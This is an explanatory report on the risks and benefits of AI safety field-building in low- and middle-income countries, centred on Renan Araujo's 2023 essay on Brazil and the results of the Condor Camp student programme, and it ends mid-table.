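# Starting AI safety work in low- and middle-income countries: risks, benefits and how they are assessed

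## What AI safety field-building is and how a first attempt can do harm

AI safety field-building is the work of recruiting, training, connecting and funding people so that more of them work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. For example, testing a model for dangerous abilities is AI safety work, while teaching a researcher to run those tests, finding her a supervisor or paying her salary is field-building. Most of the organisations that count and fund the field use "AI safety" to mean reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The term has that meaning here, though several networks in Africa and other poorer regions reject this definition as too narrow.

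The AI safety field developed around a few centres, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Since about 2022, small groups have tried to start AI safety communities in low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income threshold), most of which had none.

### What field-builders do, and who pays

A course is the easiest thing to start, and is often a reading list with a weekly online discussion. BlueDot Impact, the best-known provider, has reached more than 7,000 people with a staff of seven. A camp brings students together in person for days or weeks. A fellowship gives a participant a few months of research or policy work under a mentor. At a hackathon, teams spend a weekend on a small project and submit it to judges. Research institutes and policy advice are harder for a young group, since an institute has to employ people and an adviser has to give officials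 correct advice.

Estimates of how many people work in AI safety are rough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates in its 2026 career guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It also reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students are in full-time AI safety roles. These figures are consistent only if almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, the two counts use different definitions of the field, or the field grew a great deal within a year.

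Counts of research papers also depend on what is included as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at machine-learning and AI-ethics conferences, found 34 on AI safety in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Brainrot* (2026) counted over 2,000 for 2025, about 12% of the papers at the leading AI conferences.

Most AI safety funding comes from a few organisations. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders with its best guesses at what each gives. The 2025 figures in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy). Coefficient also funds work outside AI, and *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports over $1 billion across all its causes that year. For 2026, Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit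 that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and $1 billion from Coefficient, though the Coefficient figure covers catastrophic risks in general. Some industry money reaches the field by other routes. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists among the research organisation's backers a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

A new group in a poorer country would most likely apply to Coefficient's open call for training programmes, events and local groups, or to one of the smaller funds. Astralis, a foundation that funds AI safety work in Asia, does not accept unsolicited requests.

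### What a new country might gain

Supporters usually argue first that field-building finds talented people. 80,000 Hours argues that top performers produce far more than their peers, so finding one justifies a lot of searching. If there are talented people everywhere but AI safety courses in only some countries, a country without a course probably has talented people whom nobody has looked for.

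More trainees would not help much by themselves, though. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, well above the thousand or so people in the whole field in 2025. Some jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but employers want only a few of them. A programme in Lima or Lagos therefore helps if it finds unusually able people, or people who can do work that a Londoner could not.

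Work of that second kind includes checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Swahili as reliably as in English, and knowing which office in a given capital would handle an AI incident. Officials who can consult people with these skills may write better rules and recognise a bad proposal sooner. The last expected benefit is more informed participation in international rules on advanced AI. These rules bind only the states that join them, and a state whose delegates cannot follow the technical argument will tend to stay away or sign whatever a larger ally prefers. Having more informed countries might also lead to more disagreement in negotiations, which supporters seldom mention.

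The evidence for all this is thin. When Coefficient surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. But Coefficient funds much of this field-building, the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field, and respondents can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

A programme's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so it depends on what its participants would have done otherwise. 80,000 Hours calculates that if BlueDot's courses made each of nearly 1,000 people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. At 2% the result would be about 20 careers, and at 50% about 500.

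Counterfactual impact can also be negative when the visible effect is good. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, which Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2018 and the charity has since updated, uses the example of a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees the student take charge and does not call.

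### Three ways to do harm

Three harms recur in field-builders' own warnings, among them one from Brazil in 2023. Each needs several things to go wrong in a row.

Loss of credibility, or "poisoning the well", would run like this:

1. A new group makes the country's first approach to some audience, say computer science professors or the staff of a ministry.
2. The approach goes badly. The speaker has no answer to an obvious objection, or a scandal attaches to the group's backers.
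3. The audience blames the subject and not the speaker, because it has met no other example of the subject.
4. A better-prepared group asks for a meeting two years later, and the audience declines.

A scandal like the one in step 2 has happened. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, funded much early AI safety field-building. Its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom prosecutors charged with fraud in December 2022. Wiblin and Lempel's article now calls FTX's collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area he was associated with.

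Step 3 is the most doubtful because it requires an audience with no other source on AI safety, and international summits and well-known scientists have provided others since 2023. Step 4 requires a small audience that remembers a bad first impression for a long time. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours thinks it "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but acknowledges that people who never got involved are hard to survey. Its experience is also mostly with individuals choosing careers. A country may have thousands of students to approach but only one ministry of science, so a bad meeting at the ministry does more harm than a bad meeting with a student.

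The second fear is that a safety programme speeds up capabilities work, meaning research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful:

1. The programme teaches machine-learning skills, along with the belief that AI will matter enormously.
2. Its graduates look for jobs and find few in safety, most of them abroad.
3. Some take jobs in capabilities work, or do research that serves both purposes.
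4. AI advances faster than it would have done, because the employer could not have hired somebody equally good.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to believe. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research institute at Georgetown University, counts about 1.6 million postings for AI development jobs in the United States since 2010. Step 4 is harder to believe, because twenty camp graduates would not detectably change the pace of AI in a labour market that large. The concern is stronger if the programme finds the exceptional people it is looking for. Even then, one more able person is a much larger addition relative to a safety field of a thousand people than to the AI industry, so a programme that sends a few graduates into safety and more into industry could still do more good than harm. That depends on how much a safety researcher achieves, which nobody has measured well.

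Field-building can also speed up capabilities work through governments. A field-builder tells officials that advanced AI will be powerful and dangerous, and the officials respond to the prospect of power by funding a national effort to catch up. This matters only if the country has the money and engineers to make a difference, or if its entry spurs on a rival that has them. China meets the first condition, but few other low- and middle-income countries do.

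A first attempt can make public debate worse even while the audience keeps listening. A new group publishes quickly to show its funders some output, and journalists and officials repeat its claims without the qualifications. Other groups copy the format because it gets attention, and eventually readers who want to know whether a risk is real cannot tell careful work from careless work. Serious researchers may then avoid the topic. Wiblin and Lempel explain this avoidance by saying that people judge a body of work by how good they imagine a typical item to be, so ten weak papers hurt the reputation of five strong ones.

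This can happen only if the group's output is a large part of what its readers see. The poor papers from a weekend hackathon can hardly dilute a literature that grows by one or two thousand conference papers a year, but two confident, ill-informed voices would be enough in a national debate with a dozen regular ones. Readers must also have been likely to find something better without the group, which is far from certain where the alternative was no discussion of AI safety.

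### Why going first matters

All three chains are worse at the beginning, when an audience has little else to go on. Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement's local groups and conferences, gave one explanation in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (2017). Fidelity is how much of an idea survives being passed from one person to the next. In the children's game of telephone, a sentence whispered down a line of players comes out as nonsense, whereas the same sentence forwarded by email would arrive intact.

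Vaughan rates a channel on four things: how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can cover them, whether the speaker gets feedback, and whether people in that setting tend to change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four, while a political quarrel on Twitter fails on all of them.

Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the advice that some people should take well-paid jobs and donate much of their income. Its proponents had long papers full of conditions, but they also gave interviews, and the headlines read "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan connects this with a second model, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, that separates awareness of an idea from inclination towards it. Publicity that makes people aware of an idea without making them inclined towards it may win some followers now but reduce the number who could ever be won over. The Centre became sceptical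 of mass media and came to prefer conferences and conversation. Under this model, a field-builder in a new country would do better to hold a seminar for fifteen people than to give a television interview.

Wiblin and Lempel, writing from inside 80,000 Hours, describe its promotion of earning to give as a case of lock-in. The charity promoted the idea early because it brought easy publicity, but was not sure that it was the best advice. It has since said several times that most people should not earn to give, yet many still think this is its top recommendation. Early messages are hard to change because most people who hear of an organisation consider it only once, for a few seconds, journalists rely on earlier articles, and the message attracts staff who agree with it. A first mover can also crowd others out. People have told 80,000 Hours that they did not start a local group because one already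 existed, and the existing group then became inactive.

Going first can do good by the same mechanism. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer point out that the reputation of the first person to speak about safe AI may become linked to the whole idea. A competent founder therefore helps by speaking first if the person who would otherwise have done so is worse at it. The case for rapid growth in new countries draws on this argument.

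The two older texts are weaker evidence than their influence suggests. Both rely on the same episode, from a movement in rich English-speaking countries, and neither includes a measurement. They do make it plausible that first impressions last when an idea is complicated and the audience gives it little time. Not every distortion does serious harm, though. A listener who leaves thinking that AI safety is about faulty chatbots has missed something but may still come to the next meeting.

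### The unilateralist's curse

A careful founder may still be one of several people able to act. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take, alone, an action that affects everyone. If each member follows her own judgement, the action is taken more often than it should be, because the member with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides.

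Suppose five groups in one country are considering a television campaign about AI catastrophe, and that the campaign would be harmful, with a true value of −10 on some scale. The groups estimate its value at −25, −18, −10, −2 and +5. The average estimate is correct, but the fifth group launches the campaign because its own estimate is positive.

The danger grows with the number of groups. Suppose the campaign's true value is −1 and each group's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of mistaking the campaign for a good one. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.841ⁿ, or 58% for five groups and 82% for ten. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder often pays too much.

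The remedy is to take account of the others' judgement. Wiblin and Lempel advise founders to show a project to informed people and to drop it if a significant minority expects significant harm. (People who merely find it useless don't count.) With the same five groups and the same size of error, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Useful project (+1) goes ahead |
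|---|---|---|
| Any group may start it | 58% | over 99% |
| At least three of five must think it good | 3% | 97% |
| Two objections stop it | 0.3% | 82% |

The strictest rule stops nearly every harmful project but also blocks almost one useful project in five. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the harmful projects would do enough damage, which is surely not the case for a student reading group. Wiblin and Lempel similarly say that a few university events need little vetting, while a campaign to change government policy needs a lot. History supports the stricter rules less than the arithmetic does. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that past experience does not clearly favour their principle of conformity.

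These calculations also assume that each group's errors are independent. Five groups that learned about AI safety from the same online course may all make the same mistake, and then they will not discover it by asking each other.

The curse can also affect funders, since a project that one funder rejects as harmful can seek money from another. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives mainly to work on extinction risk from AI, around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve fast grants, according to Manifund. In 2026 the fund's administrators also set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on grants when people disagree about whether they would do more good than harm.

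A founder in a country without an AI safety community will find it harder to get such opinions. Most people she could ask live in London or the Bay Area, and they know the arguments about AI much better than they know the ministry, universities and newspapers that would form the first impressions of her project.

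## Brazil, 2022–2023: the argument for going slowly

In June 2023 Renan Araujo published an essay advising people who wanted to start AI safety work in low- and middle-income countries to begin small and take their time. Araujo, a Brazilian with a law degree, had spent the previous year on Condor Camp, which looked for talented Brazilian university students and introduced them to existential risks (those that threaten human extinction or a comparable disaster). He had also talked with dozens of people running similar projects in other countries, many of whom were promoting effective altruism more than AI safety. He called the essay a rough first draft, and was fairly confident in its account of the past year but less so in its advice.

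### Growth, crisis and sudden attention

Araujo divides the year into three phases. In the first, which ended in November 2022, funding was easy to get, particularly for experiments, and many projects in new countries counted as experiments. Their leaders were often bright generalists from the effective altruism movement who had no deep knowledge of AI safety. Araujo thinks it made sense at the time to accept such leaders. Few people in these countries had any route into work on advanced AI, so a clumsy talk could do little harm, while a good one might reach a talented student or prepare an official for when the subject became important. People in the field also learned something about an unfamiliar country from each attempt.

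Organisers had more trouble with the message. They usually presented AI as a longtermist cause, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, is hard to argue for in a country with so many urgent problems. Araujo thought it better to explain how a rare disaster would worsen familiar problems, as COVID-19 did when it disrupted schools, hospitals and economic growth. Many organisers disliked the argument from future generations and hedged by presenting AI safety alongside causes with more obvious local relevance. Araujo admits he did this more than once.

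The crisis phase began with the collapse of FTX, which removed one large funder and frightened the others. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most of its new longtermist grants. The pause ended around the turn of the year, but the standard for a grant had risen. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy set the new standard. Its staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months by value for money, added some that FTX-linked funders had made, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past spending would clearly have qualified, and another 30% would have if it met conditions such as being quick to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would have qualified was 55%. He expected total longtermist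 spending to stay level or rise, because the money now had to cover many good projects that had lost their funder.

Araujo's account of the funding is therefore broadly right. He also thinks that experimental projects suffered most, along with many projects in poorer countries. He calls this a naive guess, and Karnofsky's percentages can't confirm it because they aren't broken down by country.

According to Araujo, some projects never restarted because their young organisers could not easily wait six months for a funder to decide. Young organisers in poorer countries more often help pay their family's bills, and many believe they will get only a few chances at a career. Some had moved on by the time a grant arrived, or no longer wanted to depend on such an unstable income. Others used the quiet months to study and plan, and Araujo singles out a group in India for doing this well.

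The third phase began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. ChatGPT had already got people talking about AI, and now they began to talk about its dangers too. The Brazilian national news even covered the risk of human extinction when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, began to warn about it. Araujo found that people listened to ideas that had seemed strange a few months earlier, and that some would change careers because of them.

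Funding also began to return, though less than in 2022 and only for stronger projects, including Condor Camp. Open Philanthropy recommended a $301,197 grant for the camp. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024* (2024) lists a further $652,465 and dates the earlier support to June 2023, the month of the essay. Araujo was therefore recommending caution when his own project had the money to grow.

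He wanted the standard for new projects to stay as high as it had been during the crisis, but for a different reason. In the winter, a project could fail because of somebody else's scandal. By the summer, many more groups were talking about AI to the same officials and journalists, who couldn't easily tell which groups knew the subject.

### Losing credibility

Besides FTX, there were other scandals in those months, over racism and sexual harassment, involving prominent people in effective altruism. Araujo remarks that an affiliation with a famous university is little help to a speaker if the first search result for his name is awful. During this period he wrote two memos urging caution. *Challenges to building longtermism in Brazil* (2023) was for the country's effective altruism group. The other, for an international meeting, proposed slowing AI safety field-building worldwide.

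Araujo argues that the scandals did more damage in developing countries because people there had no earlier experience of AI safety to weigh against them. He says organisers in richer countries could point sceptics to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and suggests that these felt distant to people elsewhere. He then doubts the Oxford example, since the university ought to impress people anywhere. He also mentions "socioeconomic and historic circumstances" without explaining them. Presumably he means that a movement funded by foreign billionaires looks worse in a country with long experience of foreigners arriving with money and an agenda.

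Araujo's evidence is a set of anecdotes from Brazil, India and Mexico. Professors and other experts warned newcomers, including participants in Condor Camp, that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Araujo thinks that this put some people off and limited what some projects could achieve. He gives no numbers, and the warnings are weak evidence that scandal in particular did the harm. A professor who thinks that predictions of human extinction are cultish could have said so before the FTX scandal. If that was the objection, an organiser with a good reputation would have faced it too, and would have needed better arguments to answer it.

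Araujo thought the competent projects that survived the winter were useful because newspapers were covering AI so badly. Many journalists wanted a story about AI and controversial billionaires and did not look for anyone who understood AI. A local group that kept explaining AI accurately gained experience and some reputation, even if it reached only a small audience.

Araujo thought the main danger to credibility in the third phase was an amateurish first meeting, because the official could turn at once to one of the other interest groups asking for his time. When nobody else is talking about AI, a better group may still be able to advise the official later, even after a bad meeting. In 2023 another group could take that role within weeks, and the official might then keep the same advisers for years.

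How much harm this does depends on who the other advisers are. In Brazil, some of them were established institutions that took up AI safety in their own way. CEBRI, a foreign-policy institute, and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS-Rio) proposed a national safety institute in 2025. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights group, announced in *Data from Below #5* that one of its directors would speak at an event on AI safety before the 2026 summit in India. An official who preferred these groups to a student organisation would have lost little on most questions, but might have heard less about loss of control over advanced systems, the subject Araujo's colleagues cared about most.

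### Safety as a reason to catch up

Araujo also fears that officials will take a warning about AI as a reason to catch up. He thinks developing countries are prone to this because they often feel they carry an unfair share of the burden of global security.

Araujo compares this with Brazilian forest policy. Presidents of both left and right have described environmental protection as a luxury of rich countries, which developed first and now ask poorer ones to hold back. When he was writing, the president was sending mixed messages about whether to protect or exploit the Amazon. A request to be careful with AI could get the same response.

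An organiser might try to use this feeling by presenting safety work as a way for a country on the periphery to narrow the gap with the leaders. Araujo sees the attraction but warns that any country that is behind could use the same argument, and that it could feed a race between the United States and China. He concludes that people who lead field-building in a new country need their own solid understanding of AI safety and governance, because if they rely on borrowed talking points they will not recognise when an argument has started to work against them.

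For example, he says the United Kingdom's prime minister mixed up safety and capabilities to justify speeding up British AI. Rishi Sunak's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) does combine the two. Sunak said that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety", promised £100 million for an expert taskforce and boasted of £900 million for computing.

The history of that taskforce makes the example less clear. In April 2023 the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave it the job of accelerating British capability in large AI models and encouraging the adoption of safe ones. The government had already committed the £900 million for computing in its Budget. In June, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said that the body would lead "vital AI safety research". By September ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling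 Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. Within five months, a body set up largely to help Britain catch up had come to work largely on safety. Sunak did use safety to make a national AI programme sound responsible, as Araujo says, but people worried about safety also gained considerable influence over how the government spent the £100 million.

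Later events in Brazil fit his prediction about language rather well. CEBRI and ITS-Rio call their proposed body an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". CEBRI's *Artificial Intelligence Safety & Opportunities Institute (AISO) in Brazil* (2025) contrasts a first wave of national institutes, which concentrated on reducing risk, with a newer approach that stresses innovation and competitiveness. The proposed institute would advise rather than regulate, and CEBRI bases it on the premise that governance must balance risks and opportunities. At another of its meetings, CEBRI said developing economies want to take an active part in the transformation and not merely absorb its results.

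None of this shows that AI safety campaigners caused the desire to catch up. CEBRI traces the change of tone to the Paris summit of 2025, and governments would have known that AI was valuable without a student group telling them. Brazil has also not produced a competitor to the leading American and Chinese companies. The catch-up argument describes well how officials hear a warning about AI, but it gives little reason to expect a small group in São Paulo to speed up AI development.

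One reader of Araujo's essay similarly commented that field-builders should worry less about advancing capabilities because it was too late for such caution to make much difference. Araujo agreed that they should worry less than in the earlier phases, but not that they should stop worrying. He replied that they could still "screw up in several ways", such as by directing people to ineffective work or putting people off the field, and might leave the field stuck in a poor position. Neither example concerns capabilities, so he seems to have conceded most of the reader's point. The comment does not really address his separate worry about trainees who leave for AI companies.

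### Train first, approach officials last

Araujo recommends starting with a small educational project, such as teaching a few colleagues or looking for talented students, and not advertising it widely at first. If the project goes well, the organiser will have learned the subject and have results to show. A failure would take up only some evenings for a dozen people.

Organisers should show their plan to experienced people early, before putting months into it. Araujo thinks that newcomers from poorer countries may find this harder than people in the established centres, because they are less used to a culture of showing unfinished work to strangers and so overestimate the stakes of asking for feedback. Participants also provide feedback. Able students will argue back, and those who come to trust the organisers will introduce them to others, through whom the organisers may gradually reach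 people with more influence.

Only an organiser with both a track record and good reviews from experienced people should consider approaching senior decision-makers. Araujo had met enthusiasts who wanted to begin with a regional think tank or visits to policymakers, and he thought this was usually a mistake.

This is sensible advice about competence, but requiring good reviews has a drawback that he does not discuss. An organiser who spends two years earning the respect of researchers in London learns what convinces people there, and a Brazilian ministry may see the organiser as their representative.

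Araujo gives several reasons why he may be wrong. Moving faster might be better, because public interest in AI could fade and the first group to speak can set the tone of the debate. On the other hand, field-building might do net harm by helping capabilities more than safety, in which case even a careful programme would be a bad idea. He also doubts that the most talented people need local programmes, since they would find international opportunities anyway. And low- and middle-income countries differ so much that his advice may not apply outside Brazil.

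The case for speed is the most serious of these because Araujo partly accepts it in the essay. He writes that it is important to move relatively early, before less careful groups reach the same people, but also that the crowd makes high quality essential. Only organisers who are already good can do both. The rest have to choose between speaking early but badly and waiting until they can do it well, and the better choice depends on whether people will still listen to them later.

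### The field in Brazil since 2023

A few Brazilian groups did try AI safety work soon after the essay, and their reports give some idea of how the advice fared.

Students in Rio de Janeiro founded a university group, impactRIO, in July 2023 and began much as Araujo recommends, with reading courses. *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* (2024) reports that 26 people completed at least one course. The group's director could list only about five Brazilians who worked full time on AI safety research. In 2024 the university, which hoped to become a centre for AI in Latin America, objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew all support. This looks like the hostility Araujo described, but the director drew a lesson about paperwork. The organisers thought they had done everything correctly, but had wrongly assumed that the university would pass the information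 on to the staff who needed it. The university had earlier hosted an event on high-impact careers, which impressed its careers staff.

The director regretted the group's caution more than any rashness. Many students wanted a hackathon, but the group had not held one, mainly because it feared organising one badly. The director also thought the group was losing much of its potential by offering no research or practical projects. Dozens of able students nearby were already working on AI models and capabilities, so starting slowly did not keep them out of that work. It was hard to interest them in safety without a visible career path or a professor at the university to supervise them.

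Another student group, at the University of São Paulo's campus in Ribeirão Preto, was less hesitant. In December 2023 it held what it described as Brazil's first AI alignment hackathon, with cash prizes. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* reports 52 registrations, 30 participants and a modest three submissions. The two challenges were to fine-tune language models with human feedback and to stop them from inventing facts, both of which would also be useful to a company selling a chatbot. The organisers openly listed spreading effective altruism among their aims, a year after the collapse of FTX, and counted 12 people who were interested in joining the movement. The report mentions no damage to anyone's reputation. By mid-2024 the group in Rio believed that its counterpart had become inactive, which is a far more common end for student groups than a scandal.

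Effective altruism's reputation also seems to have survived in Brazil. FGV, one of the country's leading universities, published a favourable report on seven of its students who attended an edition of Condor Camp focused on AI safety, and it openly mentioned their visit to an effective altruism conference. *EAGxSaoPaulo 2025* (2025) describes the Brazilian movement as rapidly expanding, though this is the conference organisers' own description and they have an interest in promoting the movement. Academic criticism also continues. Félix Moreira Júnior and Camatta Moreira (2025), in *Uma crítica ao longoprazismo e aos direitos humanos de um futuro inexistente*, use dystopian fiction to attack longtermism and the idea of human rights for a future that does not exist. Judging by the paper's subject, they object to the philosophy itself, so better conduct by donors would not resolve their objection.

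*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026) is a survey by a Brazilian who has worked at the Oxford Internet Institute. It finds that local institutions are wary of AI safety because nearly all the money for it comes from American funders linked to effective altruism, and they do not want to look like "appendages of someone else's agenda". Some critics also say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harms that AI already does to marginalised people. Both objections would exist even if FTX had not collapsed. The survey cites the collapse as a warning about depending on one or two funders, because it forced projects across the region's effective altruism community to cancel their outreach.

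Poor continuity has hurt the field in Brazil more visibly than a poor reputation. The survey estimates Open Philanthropy's support for safety work in the region at roughly $800,000. That figure is either too low or based on a narrow definition, since the two grants to Condor Camp alone total about $954,000. The money did not create lasting institutions. Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City have both wound down, and the oldest surviving efforts date from 2022. Araujo now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the survey counts him among the Latin Americans doing this work from northern institutions. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety Kick-off*, the announcement of a regional network, describes the remaining efforts as often isolated, underfunded or cut off from the international discussion.

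Brazilian lawmakers also took up AI before the field had matured. The country's main AI bill, PL 2338, dates from 2023 and went through about a dozen public hearings. MLex's *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year* (2025) reports that Brazil ended 2025 with no AI law in force, and the lower house had still not voted when the regional survey appeared in 2026. The bill mentions systemic risk and requires companies to report serious incidents, but it has no provision on loss of control and no computing-power threshold above which extra duties apply. CEGIA, a Brazilian centre for AI governance, now works on both the bill and field-building. Apart Research's *HackTalk*, the notice of an online lecture in June 2026, lists both among the responsibilities of the centre's strategy director.

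An organiser who strictly followed Araujo's order from mid-2023 would have spent much of the drafting period running courses. Approaching the drafters earlier might have secured a clause on advanced AI, or it might have led to the amateurish first meeting that Araujo feared. Brazil had about five full-time researchers, so almost nobody was available to meet the drafters.

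## Condor Camp: a student camp taken from Brazil to South Africa

Condor Camp was meant to relieve this shortage of people. Its first retreat, in July and August 2022, brought together 13 Brazilian university students to discuss AI safety, pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare. Rethink Priorities, the think tank that incubated the project and employed Araujo, described it at the time as training in effective altruism and longtermism. By the third camp, in Mexico City, the main subject was AI safety. In November 2024 the organisers took the camp to South Africa. Open Philanthropy gave the project $301,197 in 2023 and another $652,465 in 2024.

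### How the camp worked

The organisers recruited mainly from top universities, looking for very able students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear route into it. According to FGV's *Condor Camp*, seven of the 17 places for Brazilians at the Mexico City camp went to students from one school of applied mathematics.

The students then lived together for about a week. They attended practical workshops, career panels, and lectures on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend). They could also question specialists during office hours, and they drafted projects to finish at home. Some students from earlier camps came back to help teach.

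After the camp, the organisers stayed in touch with the students and pointed them to openings. They also planned small project grants in South Africa, where a local group, AI Safety Cape Town, was to help students build their skills and apply for suitable opportunities within 6 to 12 months.

The camp is close to what Vaughan recommends in the fidelity model, since a week of conversation among two dozen people can convey a complicated idea. It also fits the advice in Araujo's essay to train students before approaching officials.

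### Results in Brazil

Condor Camp published its results from Brazil when it sought donations on Manifund for the South African camp. It reported that 4% of participants were in AI safety positions, 23% had engaged in AI safety research, 25% were working on community building and 32% had shifted towards AI safety careers. It did not report how many participants there were. If the second camp was about as large as the first and third, roughly 45 Brazilians had attended. About two of them would then be in AI safety positions, ten would have engaged in research, eleven would be working on community building and fourteen would have shifted towards AI safety careers, though one person could be counted in several of these groups.

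Condor also uses "position" broadly. One of its two examples is a research assistant at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance. The other is a fellow at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, which most people would call training.

There were about six community builders for each person in a position. That is a good result if their recruits eventually do safety work, but not if the recruits mostly recruit others. Condor's most concrete example is two students who wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a neural network computes its answers) and started a class on it at FGV.

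Condor also ran a follow-up survey 12 months after the second camp and 6 months after the third. The response rate was 70%, which is good for a survey of this kind, and 76% of respondents agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety.

The 30% of participants who didn't answer the survey could change this result a lot. For every 100 participants, 70 answered and about 53 credited the camp. The true share is therefore between about 53%, if none of the other 30 would have credited it, and 83%, if all of them would have. It is probably in the lower half of this range, because people who have lost interest in AI safety have less reason to answer a survey about it.

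Among respondents from the third camp alone, 90% credited the camp. If the two groups of respondents were about the same size, the figure for the second camp was about 62%. The camp may have improved, or its effect may fade between six and twelve months after the camp. Condor surveyed each group only once, so its figures are consistent with either explanation.

### What participants would otherwise have done

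Condor's main evidence of counterfactual impact comes from a question it asked only at the third camp. There, 82% of participants thought it unlikely or very unlikely that they would have achieved similar outcomes without the camp. If all 17 Brazilians answered, that is 14 people.

Answers like these are weak evidence because the respondents are guessing what would have happened without the camp. A student who first heard of AI safety there can't know whether a friend would have told her about it six months later. She may not know that online courses exist, and so may overestimate how much she depended on the camp. She may also answer favourably because she has just had a free week abroad with people she likes, the person asking invited her, and the organisers may later recommend her for a fellowship.

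The selection process adds to the problem because Condor chose able and ambitious students, who are the most likely to find another way into AI safety. *1 year update on impactRIO, the first AI safety group in Brazil* reports that 11 of the Rio group's members applied to the camp and five got in. Members also won places at other workshops and bootcamps, so at least some of Condor's students had alternatives. But Condor had helped to found the Rio group, so a student who would have learned about AI safety there without the camp might not have done so without Condor. The survey question doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

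A comparison with Arkose, which advised machine-learning professionals who might move into safety, also suggests caution. *Arkose is closing* reports that 78% of the professionals it spoke to said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, although only 52% of participants gave feedback straight after that call. One call therefore scored about as well as a week of residential teaching on Condor's similar question. It seems more likely that people tend to say yes when a helpful organisation asks whether it helped them than that the calls were remarkably good.

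The question is still worth asking, because if most participants had said they would have done the same anyway, despite their incentive to be polite, Condor would have had good reason to stop. To learn whether the camp worked, Condor would have needed to compare participants with similar students who did not attend.

### The South African camp

Condor planned a camp for 22 students with seven full days of teaching, at a cost of about $70,000. It committed $50,000 of its own money and asked donors on Manifund for another $25,000. The Manifund account of its director, Carmen Csilla Medina, shows only $656 in matched donations for the project. The camp went ahead in November 2024 with 24 participants.

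Condor reported spending $61,004, or about $2,540 per participant. The items it lists add up to $66,436, about $2,770 per participant, and it does not explain the difference. More than half went on the venue and catering. The list has no line for the salaries of Condor's permanent staff, so the full cost was probably higher.

Eight participants, a third of the camp, applied for what Condor calls entry-level positions. Its examples are Impact Academy, a training organisation, and a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. All eight passed the initial screening and two reached later stages. Condor does not report that anyone was hired.

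Six participants were working on community building. Four of them founded the first AI safety group at Witwatersrand University, and the other two founded the first at Stellenbosch University. Two participants worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Safety Institute through Condor's local partner in Cape Town. *AI Safety Cape Town's Community Update*, a notice of a public meeting, describes the partner's work as testing what AI models can do without a person directing each step. This is the camp's most impressive result, because these two participants were doing technical safety work soon after the camp and could do it from South Africa. The partner may deserve more credit than the camp, since it had the contract and the researchers.

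Participants gave the camp an average rating of 4.71 out of 5. The percentages imply that only 18 people answered some of the questions, and 15 of the 18 would recommend the camp to friends. They were more divided when Condor asked how the camp compared with similar programmes for talented students. Seven gave it 3 out of 5, so the other eleven must have averaged about 4.7.

Condor also asked participants, before and after the camp, what was stopping them from entering AI safety. The percentages it reports imply 25 replies, one more than the number of participants.

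| Barrier | Before the camp | After the camp |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 people | 8 people |
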